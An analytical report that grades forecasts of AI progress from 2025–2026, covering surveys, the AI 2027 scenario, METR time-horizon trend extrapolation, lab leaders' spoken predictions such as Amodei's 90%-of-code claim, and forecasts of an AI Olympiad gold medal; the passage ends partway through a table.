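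In October 2025, the institute extended a straight line through past ForecastBench scores to predict when AI would draw level with superforecasters, according to a 2026 Metaculus review of AI forecasting. Its central estimate was November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. The central estimate was about four months too late. LEAP had asked about AI beating superforecasters, which is a higher bar than drawing level, but the extrapolation still seems to have been more accurate than all three LEAP groups.

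Neither FutureEval nor ForecastBench publishes a separate score for questions about AI. FutureEval's spring questions included some about AI, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. But the 99 questions that professionals answered came from a list of 17 subjects, or about six per subject, so a score for AI alone would mostly measure luck.

The limited evidence suggests that AI forecasters, like human ones, underestimate AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best forecasters of both kinds do so every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one within months. A single miss is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern of underestimates on benchmarks.

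One possible cause is a habit of favoring the status quo. Metaculus instructs its own bots to give the status quo extra weight because "the world changes slowly most of the time". The superforecasters share this habit, which suits geopolitics better than AI benchmarks.

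## Forecasters who specialise in AI, and the trend lines they use

People who follow AI for a living usually work out how fast a measure has been rising and ask whether the rise will continue, rather than assume that things will stay as they are. Several publish numerical forecasts each year and grade them afterwards.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In the AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast what would be true of AI at the end of 2025. The survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025).

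The respondents were self-selected, mostly from AI Digest's followers on X and readers of its newsletter. Epoch AI found that 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. They expected faster progress than the ESPAI researchers, whose combined forecast for a similar milestone was 2047.

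| Benchmark | Best score shown to early respondents | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (operating a desktop computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |

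*RE-Bench isn't a percentage. The code that a model starts with scores 0, and an engineer's reference solution scores 1.*

These are good forecasts by the standards of the field. A rise was easy to predict, but the typical respondent correctly predicted very large rises within a year. The RE-Bench result may make the crowd look slightly more accurate than it was, because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Anthropic's or OpenAI's best model might have scored higher. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the test in December was partly different from the one respondents had made predictions about.

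SWE-bench Verified is the one benchmark in the table where the crowd forecast too high a score. Some respondents justified high forecasts by arguing that labs were optimising their models for it. Others noted that the best score was already 72% and that scores tend to rise quickly towards the maximum from there. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and calls the shortfall slightly puzzling.

Part of the explanation may be that the 72% didn't count under the survey's rules. It came from o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 while the survey was open, and Binksmith and colleagues explain that o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem. The survey accepted only single attempts, and the best such score at the end of December was 62%. Going from 72% to 88% multiplies the odds by about 2.9. The same improvement from 62% gives 82.5%, close to the actual result. This can't be the full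 explanation, because some respondents reasoned from the older figure of 55%.

A wrong starting figure also hurt the Cybench forecast, this time by making it too low. The survey listed the best score as 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45%. Applying the crowd's expected improvement to the correct figure gives 71%, which would have removed almost half of the error. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found two further causes. Some forecasters discussed how hard the tasks were but didn't extend the existing trend. Many also expected labs to withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny, but labs published them.

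The explanations respondents gave for their RE-Bench forecasts are consistent with this. Those with middling forecasts, which turned out to be the most accurate, tended to start from past rates of improvement. The lowest forecasts came with remarks such as "this was a naive guess", and a few of the highest exceeded the estimated maximum score. But only a small minority of respondents explained their forecasts, and they may have thought harder than the rest.

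Answers became more bullish after the o3 announcement. The shift was clearest on FrontierMath, where the median forecast rose from well below the eventual result to slightly above it. Later respondents therefore had an advantage unrelated to skill, and a single median for the whole survey mixes forecasts made before and after the news.

The last column of the table shows that an average of 82% of the 80% ranges contained the result, close to what good calibration would produce. This is limited evidence, because only about a third of respondents gave ranges and they were all forecasting the same four numbers. On AI company revenue, 58% of the ranges contained the result.

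The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its published ratings of how dangerous its models were.

| Rating | Median probability of a rise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |

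The Brier score for the three settled questions is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Almost all of the error comes from the weapons question. Many respondents doubted that a chatbot could give meaningful help to a novice, much the same mistake specialists and superforecasters made about virology.

After OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected in May to declare that question ambiguous, which would have excluded it from the score. By the end of the year the organisers had resolved it as a yes. Without it, the score would have been 0.14, so whether the record was good or poor depended on the organisers' decision.

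The crowd overestimated public concern about technology. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

### How *AI 2027* has held up

*AI 2027* describes, in steps of a few months, how its authors thought AI might develop up to the end of 2027. It contains enough numbers to compare with reality, and Lifland and Kokotajlo express the comparison as a pace. If a development takes nine months in the scenario and twelve in reality, the pace is 75%.

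In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. SWE-bench Verified was one of the slow measures. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation was also behind the scenario, while its revenue was slightly ahead.

The average depends on how the predictions are grouped. Seven of the fifteen were about compute, which was mostly on schedule, so a simple mean gives 75% and the median gives 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead and got 58 to 66%. They think compute is a weaker indicator of the pace of AI progress than capabilities are, and averaging by category made their own scenario look less accurate.

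They graded themselves more generously on time horizons. The horizon was growing at 104% of the pace predicted by a typical run of their 2025 model. A strict grader would instead use the graph they published, which contained an error, and the horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown there.

The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026 and found that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace, with 75% as a working figure. It had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the disappointing SWE-bench result no longer lowered the average. This may explain some of the apparent speed-up since February. The group also listed errors that the pace figure doesn't capture. The Chinese government hadn't merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as the group had predicted it would, and the leading American labs were less secure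 than expected. The group's biggest numerical error was overestimating public concern about AI, as the AI Digest crowd had also done.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, reversing the earlier verdict.

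If they're right, the scenario did better than the same group's more careful work. In August, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. That is a bad miss over three months for people with good access to current information, and they haven't been able to work out what went wrong. Lifland had also written in August that it had been right to move a personal median for superhuman coding AI to 2030, later than the December 2028 forecast from the group's 2025 model. By November, Lifland and the others all thought that AI would probably be able to replace a lab's researchers in 2027, which is a harder test than superhuman coding.

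The new verdict is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check the verdict the way they can look up a SWE-bench score.

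### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey, with forecasts that were too high for every benchmark except FrontierMath. But seven weeks after publishing forecasts for 2026, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that those for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

The 2026 forecasts included an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of managing each harder one. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones.

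Cotra scored them in mid-August with help from two AI models. Among the easier tasks, AI had finished a Pokémon game, solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and probably made a passable visual novel. It seemed close to making a coherent four-minute video. Whether it could organise a child's birthday party was unclear, since the two models gave different answers and nobody seemed to have documented a case. The harder mathematics task was to produce a publishable paper. Cotra thought AI had done this "in spirit", although several people doubted that it could write the paper up well enough. AI had not organised a wedding, made a film good enough for a festival or completed either of the harder game tasks.

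Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than expected. The tally roughly supports this, since five successes spread evenly over the year would mean three by mid-August, and there had been about four. But two of the four were judgement calls, and changing one of those verdicts would erase the difference. Cotra also points out that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI, so the list may have favoured AI.

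A forecasting record is more informative if it includes probabilities than if it only lists hits. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the coming year, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. How impressive that 48% hit rate is depends on how likely the predictions were to come true.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

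Extending a trend line takes almost no effort and can be about as accurate as forecasts from any of these people, as it was compared with individual participants in the XPT. The trend that AI specialists use most is METR's time horizon.

To measure a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on its tasks and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on the same tasks. The horizons below are for a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that steady doubling fitted the models released from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line. If the horizon starts at H and doubles every d days, after t days it is H × 2^(t/d).

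Choosing d is difficult. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 273 days later. On the slow trend, which doubles every 210 days, the horizon should by then have been 50 × 2^(273/210), or 123 minutes. The table compares this with the results for the faster trend and for a doubling time halfway between the two, then repeats the calculation for the 402 days from Opus 4.5's release to the end of 2026.

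| Doubling time | Forecast for November 2025 | Forecast for December 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 2 hours 3 minutes | 18 hours |
| 172.5 days (halfway) | 2 hours 30 minutes | 24 hours |
| 135 days | 3 hours 23 minutes | 38 hours |
| METR's measurement | 4 hours 49 minutes | |

All three forecasts for November 2025 were too low, and the slow trend gave less than half of the true figure. The fast trend came closest, but nobody could have used it in February 2025 because it is based partly on models released later that year.

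The halfway forecast for the end of 2026 is 24 hours, the same as Cotra's median. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, couldn't tell whether the recent acceleration was real, and raised the median to 24. Todd describes doing the same with many forecasts in early 2025.

A forecaster who thinks the old trend is as likely to return as the new one is to last should give a median between 18 and 38 hours, even if they consider 24 hours itself fairly unlikely. Their forecast will probably miss, but by less than if they had committed to the wrong trend. The fast trend continued, so everyone who had hedged this way was too low. Their errors largely reflect the same reasonable bet, though they look like a widespread failure to take AI seriously.

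Hedging made sense because the evidence in early 2025 was thin, and some bolder expectations did fail. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that the time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Cotra also gave a range, from 15 hours at the 20th percentile to 40 at the 80th. That range is wide enough to include both trends, so grading only the median would leave out part of the forecast.

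By the spring of 2026, forecasters had less reason to stay with the old trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI capability and tested how well they predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Yet the LEAP panel's forecasts that spring still implied a doubling about every seven months.

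Extrapolation also involves more judgement than it seems to. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over a year, the horizon would grow 4.6-fold at the first rate and 6.9-fold at the second. Two people could therefore extend "the METR trend" correctly over the same year and get forecasts 50% apart, with the higher one about 1.5 times the lower.

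The measurements are now becoming less reliable. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. That is above even the fast trend, which gives about seven hours for that date. But METR has few tasks that long, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the result is compatible with either trend. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It may therefore never be clear whether Cotra's 24-hour forecast was right, although almost all the evidence since January suggests that it was too low. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

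### Shorter horizons and fresher information

The AI Digest respondents were much closer on most of their benchmarks than the XPT's participants had been on MATH and MMLU, partly because they were forecasting one year ahead and the XPT's participants were forecasting about two.

An error about the speed of progress compounds. Someone who expects a doubling every 210 days when the true figure is 135 will be too low by a factor of about 2 after one year, and by more than 7 after three. A one-year forecaster therefore looks far more competent than a three-year forecaster who made the same misjudgement. Respondents in January 2025 had also seen o3, whereas the XPT's participants hadn't seen ChatGPT.

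These advantages probably don't fully explain the AI Digest crowd's accuracy. LEAP's panelists also had recent results and only had to look about thirteen months ahead when they forecast LiveCodeBench Pro, yet their forecast failed within weeks. The comparison is harsh, though, because that benchmark is small.

The respondents may have forecast well because of what they knew. Those who knew that labs were training reasoning models on code had good reason to expect large gains on coding tests. But people who sign up for a survey like this one also tend to expect fast progress, and in 2025 that expectation was right. One year of results can't separate the two explanations. Results from a year of slower AI progress would separate them better, but these forecasters haven't yet been tested in one.

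## Lab leaders' public predictions

Specialists usually publish forecasts with a number and a range, while lab leaders more often make theirs when answering an interviewer's question, so a grader has to work out afterwards exactly what they predicted. Amodei's prediction about code was a few months late, a year late or wrong, depending on how the grader interprets it.

### Turning a spoken sentence into a forecast

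On March 10, 2025, while talking about AI and jobs, Amodei predicted that AI would soon be "writing 90 percent of the code", saying "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it.

Anyone grading these predictions needs Amodei's exact words because the press changed them within days. Fortune (2025) wrote that AI would be writing 90% "of all the code produced", although Amodei hadn't said "all". Entrepreneur told readers that AI would write every line of code within a year, when he had said only that it "may". Both articles also quoted the "may" sentence correctly.

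Three to six months from March 10 is June 10 to September 10, 2025. September 10 is the fair deadline, since the forecast would have been correct if what it predicted had happened by then.

Scoring these predictions requires converting their hedges into probabilities. "I think" suggests that Amodei considered the 90% claim more likely than not. The AI safety group Redwood Research took the middle of his range, 4.5 months, as his median and inferred that he saw about a 65% chance of the claim coming true within six months. If it didn't, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.65², or 0.42. The "may" in the twelve-month claim is harder to convert. If that claim failed, it would score 0.16 for someone who reads "may" as a 40% chance, but 1, the worst possible score, for someone who relies on Entrepreneur's version, which has no hedge.

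It is also unclear whose code he meant. He had just said "What we are finding", which sounds like a report from inside Anthropic, but "a world where AI is writing essentially all of the code" sounds like a claim about software in general. The broad reading seems closer to what he said, though the narrow one is more generous to him.

Finally, Amodei said in the same answer that people would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it. "Writing" code therefore doesn't mean replacing programmers, and it isn't evidence against him that Anthropic still employs engineers. It's less clear whether "code" includes a script that someone runs once and deletes, which turns out to matter a great deal.

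### Anthropic's own code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's shared codebase before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. If the share was 3%, reaching 90% in six months meant doubling the odds about eight times.

In October 2025, a month after the deadline, Amodei told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, put the company-wide share of merged lines of code at roughly 50%. It estimated that only a minority of teams had reached 90%, but that the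 company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% when counting all useful code, including scripts that run once.

Later statements from Anthropic varied for much the same reason. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. A company spokesperson put the figure at 70% to 90% (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*), and TechSpot quoted the finance chief, Krishna Rao, as saying "90%-plus". Anthropic then published a measurement showing that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of merged lines. It explained that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more also counted scripts and experimental code.

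Anthropic's first formal company-wide figure above 90% for the share of code contributions attributed to Claude is for September 2026. Montoro (2026) reports it in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, citing the document that Anthropic filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The filing doesn't define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a set of changes.

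September 2026 was 18 months after the prediction, which gives a delay ratio of 3 against the six-month deadline and 6 against the three-month one. Both ratios are maximums, because Claude may have passed 90% earlier. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, when people wrote almost all of the code. If engineers had still written as much by hand as in 2024, Claude's share would have been seven-eighths, or 87.5%. They were writing less by hand, so the true share was probably higher. The 80% figure is also a minimum, since Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and other software automatically generates some of the remainder. Claude probably reached 90% of merged code in the spring or summer of 2026.

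| What counts | When AI reached 90% | Delay ratio (six months) | Delay ratio (three months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Probably between October 2025 and June 2026 | 1.2 to 2.5 | 2.3 to 5 |
| Code merged at Anthropic | Probably spring or summer 2026 | About 2.5, at most 3 | About 5, at most 6 |
| All software | Not by June 2026 | Over 2.6 | Over 5.2 |

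Redwood Research, which had expected the prediction to fail, estimated that it had outscored Amodei by a little over one bit. This modest margin means that Redwood had given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei had.

Even if the prediction had come true, it would have been less impressive than it sounds, because AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would have bothered to write before. This raises AI's share of code without replacing much human work. Redwood guessed in 2025 that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive. In a March 2026 poll of Anthropic's researchers, the median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

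### Everyone else's code

On the broad reading, the prediction missed by a wide margin. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that programmers in the United States were writing around a third of new functions with AI support by the end of 2024, based on an analysis of 30 million Python contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive put the figure at his company at about 30%.

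DX, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' work, asks developers how much of their merged code AI wrote. They estimated 24% in the last quarter of 2025, after Amodei's deadline had passed, 34% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52% in the second. These self-reported figures are imprecise, and an earlier DX report gave 27.4% instead of 34% for the first quarter of 2026, but all of them are far below the 90% Amodei predicted.

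Measures that rely on AI agents labelling their own work give far lower figures. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that agents' share of activity in one set of open-source projects rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. This measure misses code that programmers generated with AI but submitted under their own names. By contrast, Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code in 2026, according to a report cited in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026). Even one of the leading labs was therefore still below the level Amodei had predicted a year after he had said AI would reach it.

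### Twelve predictions by lab leaders

The code prediction is famous partly because it failed. The table below also includes cautious predictions and ones that came true. Most of the wording comes from the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, Altman's essays and the collection by jessicata. Each deadline is the latest date the wording allows.

| Made | Source | Prediction | Deadline | Result by December 2026 | Delay ratio |
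|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Musk | AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed | Over 1 |
| January 2025 | Altman | The first AI agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | True of programming, missed elsewhere | Over 1 outside programming |
| March 2025 | Amodei | Anthropic's models may need its third level of safeguards this year | End of 2025 | True in May 2025 | 0.2 |
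| March 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed, then true at Anthropic | At most 3 at Anthropic |
| March 2025 | Amodei | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Didn't happen | Over 1 |
| April 2025 | Zuckerberg | AI writes most of the code for Meta's own AI work | October 2026 | Probably true | Probably 1 or less |
| June 2025 | Altman | Systems that work out novel insights are likely in 2026 | End of 2026 | True | Under 1 |
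| 2025 | Musk | AI smarter than any human at anything, "for sure" by next year | End of 2026 | Open, and likely to miss | |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | An automated research intern | September 2026 | True, by OpenAI's account | 1 |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | AI can make "very small discoveries" in 2026 | End of 2026 | True, and far exceeded | Under 1 |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | AI makes more significant discoveries "in 2028 and beyond" | 2028 or later | True in 2026 | 0.4 or less |
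| January 2026 | Amodei | AI may do most or all of software engineering from start to finish | January 2027 | Open | |

The individual rows of this table are more useful than the share of predictions that came true, which is meaningless because it depends on how many cautious predictions the table includes.

Amodei made a little-remembered prediction about safeguards in the same conversation as the one about code. He said Anthropic might reach its third safety level that year. This level covers models that could substantially help an unskilled person to make, for example, a biological weapon. Anthropic switched on the level's safeguards ten weeks later because it could no longer rule out that its new model needed them.

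OpenAI's predictions about AI discoveries were much too cautious, which is not what one would expect if OpenAI was trying to create excitement. The company expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" that it would make more significant ones from 2028. By October 2026, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, and it seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems.

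Altman had set September 2026 as the target for an AI research intern, and OpenAI announced that month, in a post titled *Research acceleration*, that it had met the target. This is the hardest success to judge, partly because "intern" can mean someone who needs constant help or someone who does most of a project alone. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That seems a fair description of an intern, but OpenAI was judging its own work against a goal it had set itself.

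Zuckerberg's prediction is hard to check because Meta hasn't published a figure for the projects he was talking about. But developers in the DX survey attributed half of their code to AI by the spring of 2026, so it would be surprising if AI wrote less than half of the code for an AI lab's own projects by October.

Some leaders don't appear in the table because the deadlines for their best-known forecasts are still years away. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that systems that could come up with relativity from what Einstein knew are three to five years away. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, said in 2024 that AI would do well on any human test within five years.

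The table also leaves out predictions that leaders recalled only after they had come true. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019 he and others had predicted that within five years models would earn billions of dollars and help write code. He may well have, but a grader can't count a prediction without a record from the time, because people remember their successes better than their failures. In early 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the previous three years had gone about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". On a three-year forecast, a two-year delay would give a delay ratio of about 1.7.

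### Todd's six-to-eighteen-month rule

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with results and suggested, as a rule of thumb, that what lab leaders say will happen in 6 months will take 6 to 18 months, a delay ratio of 1 to 3.

The code prediction fits the rule if it was about Anthropic, where AI was writing 90% of the code within 18 months. If it was about all code, it probably breaks the rule, which would have required AI to be writing 90% of it by September 2026. DX's figure for the spring was 52%. If the odds of code being AI-written had kept growing as fast as they did between the first two quarters of 2026, the summer figure would have been around 70%, or 76% starting from DX's lower estimate for the first quarter.

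OpenAI's research intern prediction came true on time, at one end of the range. But four predictions in the table came true before their deadlines, two of them in less than half the time allowed. Applying Todd's rule to OpenAI's statement about significant discoveries would have put the discoveries in 2028 at the earliest, and perhaps in the 2030s.

The rule is also hard to refute. Under it, the deadline for Altman's prediction about agents extends to the start of 2028, and the deadline for Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human extends to the middle of 2029. Neither prediction can count against the rule before those dates, however badly it missed its original deadline.

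The rule works best for bold spoken claims about the next few months, which seem to be what it describes, and poorly for cautious written ones. The subject also seems to matter. The predictions that came true earlier than predicted were about what AI can do in a lab, while those that ran late were mostly about how widely people would use AI or how completely it would match people. Metaculus forecasters erred in the same two directions, underestimating benchmark results and overestimating some other quantities. A dozen hand-picked predictions can't establish this pattern, but it's a better guide than applying a single range to everything a chief executive says.

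### Why leaders' predictions go wrong, or right

Amodei's code prediction was off by about a year, although few people can have had a better view of Anthropic's models and engineers. In October 2025 he even overstated the share of code that AI was writing at the time. Lab leaders see new models months before anyone else, which should make them especially good at short-range predictions about their own companies, but this access doesn't help much if nobody has measured the relevant quantity carefully or if the speaker hasn't looked at the data.

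Accurate predictions haven't always required inside information. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic but not one of its leaders, predicted that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February 2026, with a time horizon of about 12 hours. Outsiders could have made the same forecast, because extending the faster of the two public trends from GPT-5 gives 12 hours by the end of June 2026.

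Commercial interest is the most popular explanation for predictions that are too early. Redwood Research points out that Amodei had reason to suggest both that AI was advancing quickly and that he had been right. But he may simply have believed what he predicted, since people who expect rapid progress are the ones who start AI companies. The dates alone don't distinguish between these explanations, because both would lead to early predictions. OpenAI's caution about discoveries shows only that companies with a commercial incentive to predict rapid progress don't always do so.

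Leaders' responses to a missed prediction are more revealing than the miss itself. A sincere optimist can easily say "I was about a year early." Amodei instead called the prediction "absolutely true" and qualified it only when Benioff asked. Redwood was more worried by this than by the original error, partly because Anthropic's plan for reducing AI risks depends on people trusting what it says about its models. One exchange on a stage isn't much evidence of character, though, and Anthropic later published a careful figure that was lower than its leaders' estimates.

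Leaders can also make some predictions come true. A chief executive who wants AI to write 90% of the company's code can tell engineers to use it for everything, and Redwood suspected that some of Anthropic's share came from staff using Claude as much as possible to learn how. Labs also set some of the criteria. OpenAI decided what its research intern had to do, and Anthropic decides when a model needs stronger safeguards. No leader has this control over the whole software industry, so if it matters, leaders should predict their own companies more accurately than the world. That was true for code, where Anthropic reached 90% while the industry was still far behind. But AI labs would probably adopt AI first even without a prediction, so the comparison is weak evidence. Anthropic also missed Amodei's deadline despite his control over the company.

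The effect of journalism is easier to isolate because anyone can compare an article with the transcript. Reporters described Amodei's prediction as broader and more certain than it was, which made the miss look worse. Some coverage also exaggerated in his favour. ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself* presented Krieger's February 2026 remark that "Claude is now writing Claude" as validating the prediction, even though the deadline had passed five months earlier and a company spokesperson had given a figure of 70% to 90% days before. Misquotation explains only part of the forecast's bad reputation, because Amodei was late even on the most generous reading of his exact words.

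### Websites that track predictions

Several websites now score public predictions about AI, but their records are still too small to rank anyone. By September 4, 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 forecasts and marked one as correct, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. One of the four misses was by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked for Google but didn't run a lab. The other three were by lab leaders, one each by Musk, Altman and Amodei. A group that was right half the time would miss all three about one time in eight.

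The Ledger's verdicts also depend on how it turns a remark into a test. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The Ledger counts this as met only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and marks it as missed because the number of radiologists in the US grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That is a fair test of his career advice, but not of his prediction that AI would read scans better than radiologists, because a hospital may keep its radiologists for many reasons even if a program is more accurate.

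A verdict of "missed" also doesn't show how large the error was. The Ledger marks both Amodei's prediction about code and Hinton's about radiologists as "missed", although AI was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code 12 months after Amodei's deadline, while the number of radiologists was still rising. A delay ratio would show that difference.

The AI Prophecy Index (2025) is larger, with 56 predictions, but all of them come from three outside analysts, so it has no record for lab leaders. Its verdicts are written with the help of AI. One confirms a prediction that big technology companies would earn $100 billion a year from AI, but the total it uses is the entire revenue of three cloud businesses, much of which has nothing to do with AI. The site also states that AI's gold medal at the 2025 Olympiad required solving all six problems, but according to the Ledger, Google DeepMind's system won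 it with five.

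## Mathematics forecasts compared across all the sources

Mathematics allows the most direct comparison between sources, since AI researchers, panels, platforms, specialists and several individuals have all forecast AI's progress in it. These forecasts are also easier to score than Amodei's remark about code, because a proof is either right or wrong and a contest has a medal cutoff. But AI has exceeded expectations by more in mathematics than almost anywhere else, so the comparison favors anyone who expected fast progress. The same people might do worse on a subject where AI moved slowly.

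### A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems set over two days at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company's account that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, had no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind soon announced the same score. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* calls the medals unofficial because the models took an approximation of the exam outside the contest.

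The best-documented early forecasts are from Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been at the Olympiad in 2008. In November 2021 they were looking for a near-term question on which their views of AI progress clearly differed. They settled on whether an AI would win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's as at least 16%.

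Christiano had at first thought 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs, and later called his first reaction a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are. He worried that a conventional theorem-proving program might get lucky in an easy year by solving the geometry problem, an inequality and a couple of other mechanical problems. He gave AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of the four years. The 2025 models failed on the hardest problem, as he had forecast, but they were general language models, which he hadn't expected to win.

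Christiano also proposed in advance how to score the bet. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Some readers thought that even one bit was too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and Christiano largely agreed. AI Forecast Ledger's verdict that Yudkowsky's forecast was correct is also generous, because he gave gold a probability of "at least 16%", which was higher than Christiano's but not a prediction that an AI would win.

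XPT participants gave their final answers almost a year later, in October 2022. By then AI had jumped to 50.3% on the MATH benchmark, a result Christiano and Yudkowsky couldn't have known when they made their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of gold by July 2025, almost the same as Christiano's earlier figure, and that the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, about a seventh of Yudkowsky's 16%.

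The highest early forecast came from a play-money market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which opened in early 2022 to let people bet along with Christiano and Yudkowsky. One trader reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40% and thought the bet was a bargain, but complained that the money would be locked up for years. Even 40% was 17 times the superforecasters' probability. It's hard to know how much credit the traders deserve, because a price can be right by accident when nobody thinks it's worth correcting, and another user remarked that the market had behaved oddly early on.

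| Source | Date of forecast | Chance of gold |
|---|---|---|
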